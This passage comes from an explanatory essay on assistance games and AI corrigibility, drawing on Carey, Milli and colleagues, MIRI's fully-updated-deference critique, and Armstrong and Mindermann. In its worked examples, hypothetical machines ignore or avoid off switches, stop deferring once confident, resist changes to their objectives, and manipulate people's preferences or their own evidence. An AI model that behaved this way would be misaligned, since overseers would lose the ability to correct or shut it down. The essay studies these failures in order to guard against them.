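Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitating assistant and 4.0 for a human expert. They were impressed by how it learned from corrections. When a player broke one or two wrongly placed blocks, the assistant often removed the rest itself.

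The study is good evidence that an assistance game with an enormous number of possible goals can produce a useful assistant. It is weaker evidence that such assistants are better than those trained with RLHF, because the comparison included only the imitation stage that normally comes before RLHF. The researchers left out full RLHF because raters would find it hard to judge single moves, such as a step to the left.

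They also suggest how to train a language model in this way. The possible goals would be written descriptions of tasks, a second language model would play the user, and a third would judge whether the task was done. The model being trained would not know the task at first, so it would have a reason to ask clarifying questions. But its reward would be the judge's verdict, which is another proxy.

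## When does uncertainty stop protecting?

A machine that defers to people because it is unsure what they want will stop deferring once it is confident enough, whether or not its confidence is justified. It can become wrongly confident if its prior leaves out the true objective, or if its model of how people make mistakes is wrong. Even a machine with neither fault will ask people for guidance less often as it learns what they want.

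### Objectives the machine never considered

Bayesian updating can't raise a probability of zero, so a machine can't discover the true objective if that objective isn't among the hypotheses it considers. Evidence may even make it more confident, because the machine settles on whichever wrong hypothesis fits best.

Suppose the publication program starts with two equally likely hypotheses about a head of department. In the first, the head wants many papers and would refuse 10% of proposals to split a study. In the second, the head wants strong papers and would refuse 80%. The head actually wants papers that engineers can use, which is not one of the program's hypotheses, and refuses 30%. After 20 proposals and 6 refusals, the program calculates odds of more than 5,000 to 1 that the head wants many papers.

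*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows how a mistake like this can defeat an off switch. (CIRL is an older name for assistance games.) A *corrigible* system lets people correct it. It shuts down when told to, doesn't try to prevent or cause a shutdown order, and builds only helpers that also obey such orders.

In Carey's example, a machine chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky one worth $2 - 52\theta$. The person knows $\theta$, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. In 10% of cases, a programming error reverses a sign and the machine uses $2 + 52\theta$ instead. It is still uncertain about $\theta$, but it now expects the risky option to be worth 2 or 54 and prefers it either way, so the uncertainty no longer matters. The 5% of cases in which the machine is faulty and $\theta$ is 1 reduce the average result by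 2.5, which is more than all the other cases can add.

An off switch doesn't help because the faulty machine expects at least 2 from carrying on and 0 from shutting down, so it ignores the order. If the designers hard-code obedience to the shutdown order, the person can achieve an average of 0.9 by ordering the safe option and then shutting down any machine that disobeys. But the faulty machine will avoid the situations in which the switch works if it can.

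Carey also tries changing the reward for shutting down. If the reward is large, even a working machine shuts itself down and achieves nothing. Another approach, *utility indifference*, gives the machine the same reward for shutting down as it expects from carrying on. This works if avoiding the switch leaves the machine slightly worse off, but fails if the machine gains slightly, for example by getting spare parts from the dismantled switch.

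The theorems about deference don't cover these cases because they assume that the machine's posterior is correct. *Human Control* (2023) gives four conditions that together ensure a machine in an assistance game shuts down when it is certain that a vigilant person would ask it to. Two of them are that the person never asks for shutdown when it isn't needed and that the machine knows what the person has observed, and designers could rarely be sure of either.

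### Would a broader prior help?

A natural reply is to give the machine a prior that allows for its designers' mistakes. Suppose Carey's faulty machine assigned the correct reward function a probability of 1%, and that the person gives the wrong order 0.5% of the time. An order to shut down would raise that probability to about 50%. The expected value of carrying on would then be about −11, so the machine would obey. Any prior above about 0.6% would be enough to make it obey.

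*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) supports this reply with simulations. In its setup, a robot receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The robot can outperform one that always obeys only by sometimes disobeying. With a correct model of the person, the best robot does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, and it follows every order only if the person never errs.

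Milli and colleagues then gave robots the wrong set of features. Robots that ignored some of the features the person cared about obeyed less than they should have, and sometimes did worse than blind obedience. Robots with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they would have with the correct model, but still learned to outperform blind obedience. Milli and colleagues conclude that designers should err on the side of including too many features.

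A missing feature can make a sensible order look like a mistake. Suppose a traveller can choose between three flights that cost \$100, \$200 and \$300 and take 5, 6 and 7 hours. She orders the \$200 flight because the other two fly overnight. A program that scores flights by a weighted sum of price and duration always gives the middle flight the average of the other two scores, so no weights can make it score higher than both. The program therefore treats her order as a mistake and books a different flight.

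More orders won't solve this problem. Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, reports that a robot with an incomplete model of preferences keeps taking suboptimal actions indefinitely. But the robot may be able to detect the problem. Milli and colleagues had a robot obey its first ten orders, then check how often it would have obeyed if each order had been its only evidence. A robot with all the right features would almost always have obeyed, so if the rate was too low, the robot kept following orders. When features were missing, this robot did better than one without the check, and it did just as well when none were missing.

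Testing how accurately a robot predicts a person's choices can't detect every fault. Carey describes a robot that can't distinguish a good action from a bad one. The person always chooses the good action. The robot predicts every choice correctly and passes the test, but then performs the bad action for ever. If the good action was shutting down, the robot would never shut down.

A broader prior also takes more computation. Carey argues that reasoning about every possible world and every possible value function is intractable, so designers will have to use approximations, which can contain mistakes too. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that is simple enough to verify and works even if the rest of the system is wrong. The machine should have no incentive to remove the module and a slight incentive to keep it. Carey thinks such a system is feasible but doesn't construct one.

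### When the machine has learned enough

A machine with a good prior may still stop deferring because it has learned what it needed to know. Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, MIRI, raised this problem of *fully updated deference* against Russell's proposal, as *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) recounts. (CHAI is Russell's research centre at Berkeley.) According to the entry *Fully updated deference*, designers hope that the machine will let them shut it down because they know something about its goal that it doesn't. But it would do better to learn the goal by observing them. Once it has learned the goal, it has no reason to defer.

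The Off-Switch Game shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose again that an action is worth +10 or −15 and that the person errs 5% of the time. If the machine assigns a probability of 0.8 to the action being good, deferring is worth 7.45 and acting is worth 5, so it asks. At 0.99, deferring is worth 9.40 and acting is worth 9.75, so it acts without asking. If the person said no anyway, the machine would still estimate an 84% chance that the action was good, and the expected value of going ahead would be about 6.

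A single approval raises a probability of 0.8 to about 0.987. The machine stops deferring above about 0.97, so it won't ask for approval if the same decision comes up again.

Whether this is a problem depends on whether the machine's confidence is justified. The table gives the total value of 100 actions, each of which the machine believes has a 99% chance of being good.

| Actions that are really good | Machine acts without asking | Machine defers |
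|---|---|---|
| 99 of 100 | 975 | 940 |
| 50 of 100 | −250 | 438 |

If the machine is right, deferring makes people worse off, because the person would probably block the one bad action but would also block about five good ones. As with the car that ignores a toddler, there is little reason to object to the machine not deferring.

People need the off switch when the machine is confidently wrong, but that is also when the machine ignores it. The machine makes the same calculation whether it is right or wrong, so it can't tell the two cases apart. Fully updated deference is therefore most dangerous when the machine has a bad prior or learns badly. A correct machine that stops asking may be doing its job, but designers can't rely on its uncertainty to protect them if they have made a mistake.

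*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* gives the example of an AI that plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humans' favourite colour. The AI isn't sure which colour people like best, so it has a reason to find out. But it has no reason to let anyone stop it from making paperclips, because it is certain about that part of the goal. A machine that asks questions may therefore still be unwilling to accept correction. The forum question *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* adds that even a permanently misaligned machine would try to learn people's preferences, because the information is useful to it.

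One reply is that preferences change, so the machine never finishes learning. Suppose the machine is now certain that the action is good, but each month there is a 5% chance that the person's preference changes. The new preference again has an 80% chance of favouring the action. After four months, the machine's probability that the action is good falls to 0.963, and it asks again. If the monthly chance of a change is 1%, it waits about a year and a half before asking.

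This preserves some uncertainty, but the machine must have a realistic model of how preferences change, and it must not influence them. Neth notes that a machine might have an incentive to change people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. Russell has a similar worry about social media algorithms that maximise engagement. A machine that changed people in this way could let them switch it off and still do harm, because they would no longer want to switch it off.

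### What behaviour can't show

Both replies assume that the machine learns correctly from what people do. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove that a machine can't work out what people want from their behaviour alone, even if it has observed enough to predict every choice.

They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward function into a policy. The planner includes all of the person's skill, biases and mistakes. The machine sees only the resulting policy,

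$$\pi = p(R),$$

and has to work out both parts. For any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them. A person's behaviour therefore rules out no reward function unless the machine assumes something about the planner.

In the Off-Switch Game, suppose that a person allows good actions 95% of the time and blocks bad ones 95% of the time. Her answers would be the same whether she wanted good results and made mistakes 5% of the time or wanted bad results and made mistakes 95% of the time. If the machine considers these two error rates equally likely, her answer gives it no information about whether the action is good for her. If the probability that the action is good for her is 0.8, deferring is worth 2.5 and acting is worth 5, so the machine has no reason to ask.

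The second explanation seems absurd, and scientists usually rule out such explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't work here. They measure complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Reversing both takes only a few more instructions, so the explanation that a person wants the opposite of what we suppose and always plans backwards is about as simple as the sensible one.

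Other bad explanations may be even simpler. One is that the person wants nothing and follows a fixed policy. Another is that the person wants to do exactly what they do at each moment, so they never make mistakes. A sensible explanation needs far more detail about human biases. In one experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, irrelevant numbers changed how much people would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

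The claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture supported by qualitative arguments. The results about simplicity assume a "reasonable" programming language, since any explanation could be the shortest in a contrived one. But reversing both the planner and the reward function is easy in any ordinary language, so the problem of opposite preferences doesn't depend on the conjecture.

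People can still judge what others want, and they often agree about when someone is being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about likely preferences and roughly rational behaviour that observation alone can't supply. Designers who tried to give a machine these assumptions would have to decide whose to use, because judgements of rationality differ between cultures. Even one person can describe their own values differently depending on the order of the questions.

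The methods in the last two sections already rely on such assumptions. Inverse reward design assumes that designers make random errors, and the Off-Switch Game assumes that the machine has an accurate estimate of how often people err. The result doesn't imply that these methods will fail, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that current methods can work well on many well-specified problems. But more observations of the same kind can't show whether the assumptions are right.

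### Is the learning rule itself a proxy?

A machine that learns people's preferences uses a rule to infer them from behaviour. If the designers set this rule in advance and the machine never revises it, the machine pursues whatever the rule infers, and the rule is itself a fixed proxy.

Suppose a machine assumes that a person makes independent mistakes 5% of the time. In fact, she tends to overlook harm that arrives late, so she approves a harmful action seven times out of ten. The machine starts with a probability of 0.8 that the action is good. After seven approvals and three refusals, it calculates odds of about 500,000 to 1 that the action is good. Her answers were real evidence about her, but the machine interpreted them using a false assumption about her mistakes, and it now has no reason to ask again.

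Designers could make the machine uncertain about the rule as well, but it would then need another rule for choosing between rules, and at some level a rule has to stay fixed. The practical question is whether a good enough learning rule is easier to write than a good enough objective. It may well be, because the same rule can serve many people and tasks, and some mistakes in it are harmless. For example, Milli and colleagues prove that if a robot picks whichever preferences make a person's orders most probable, being wrong about how random those orders are doesn't change its actions. But they assume that the person errs at random, and systematic errors, such as overlooking late harm, are more dangerous.

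Designers also can't make the rule as broad as possible, because a machine that considers every kind of human error equally likely can't learn anything from what people do. Including many possible preferences still helps, as the robots with extra features show.

The machine may also influence what it learns. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, points out that when an agent updates its values, it is selecting the values it will have later. If a machine prefers some values to others, it may try to control the evidence, for example by asking only questions whose answers it expects to support those values. Exact Bayesian updating offers some protection, because a machine that uses it can't expect new evidence to move its beliefs in a chosen direction on average. A machine that only approximates Bayesian updating might not have this protection.

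### Can people keep correcting the machine?

If no prior or learning rule is reliable enough on its own, people could keep correcting the machine while it works. The theorems in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* assume an objective written in advance, so they don't cover this case. Marklund and colleagues expect continual updating to make the designers' task easier because people can respond to what they see the machine do, the machine can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it may learn directly from its environment what people want.

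Human oversight, questions and evidence from the environment each help with a different problem. People watching the machine may notice a consequence that nobody included in the prior, as when the traveller sees that the program has booked an overnight flight. Questions help only where the machine is already uncertain, so the paperclip maker would ask about colours. The environment contains a lot of evidence about what people want, because they have shaped much of it, but the machine still needs a rule for interpreting that evidence.

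Feedback that arrives only as more data can't repair a fault in the learning rule that processes it. To repair such a fault, people have to be able to change the rule itself or the list of objectives the machine considers. A machine that is confident in its current estimate would predict that such a change will make things worse, so it may have the same reason to resist the change as Carey's faulty machine has to ignore the off switch. Continual correction therefore depends on people keeping a way to intervene that works even when the machine predicts that intervention will make things worse, which Carey's verified module is meant to provide.

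People also have to notice mistakes while they can still reverse them. Marklund and colleagues leave open under what conditions continual updating can prevent a catastrophe.
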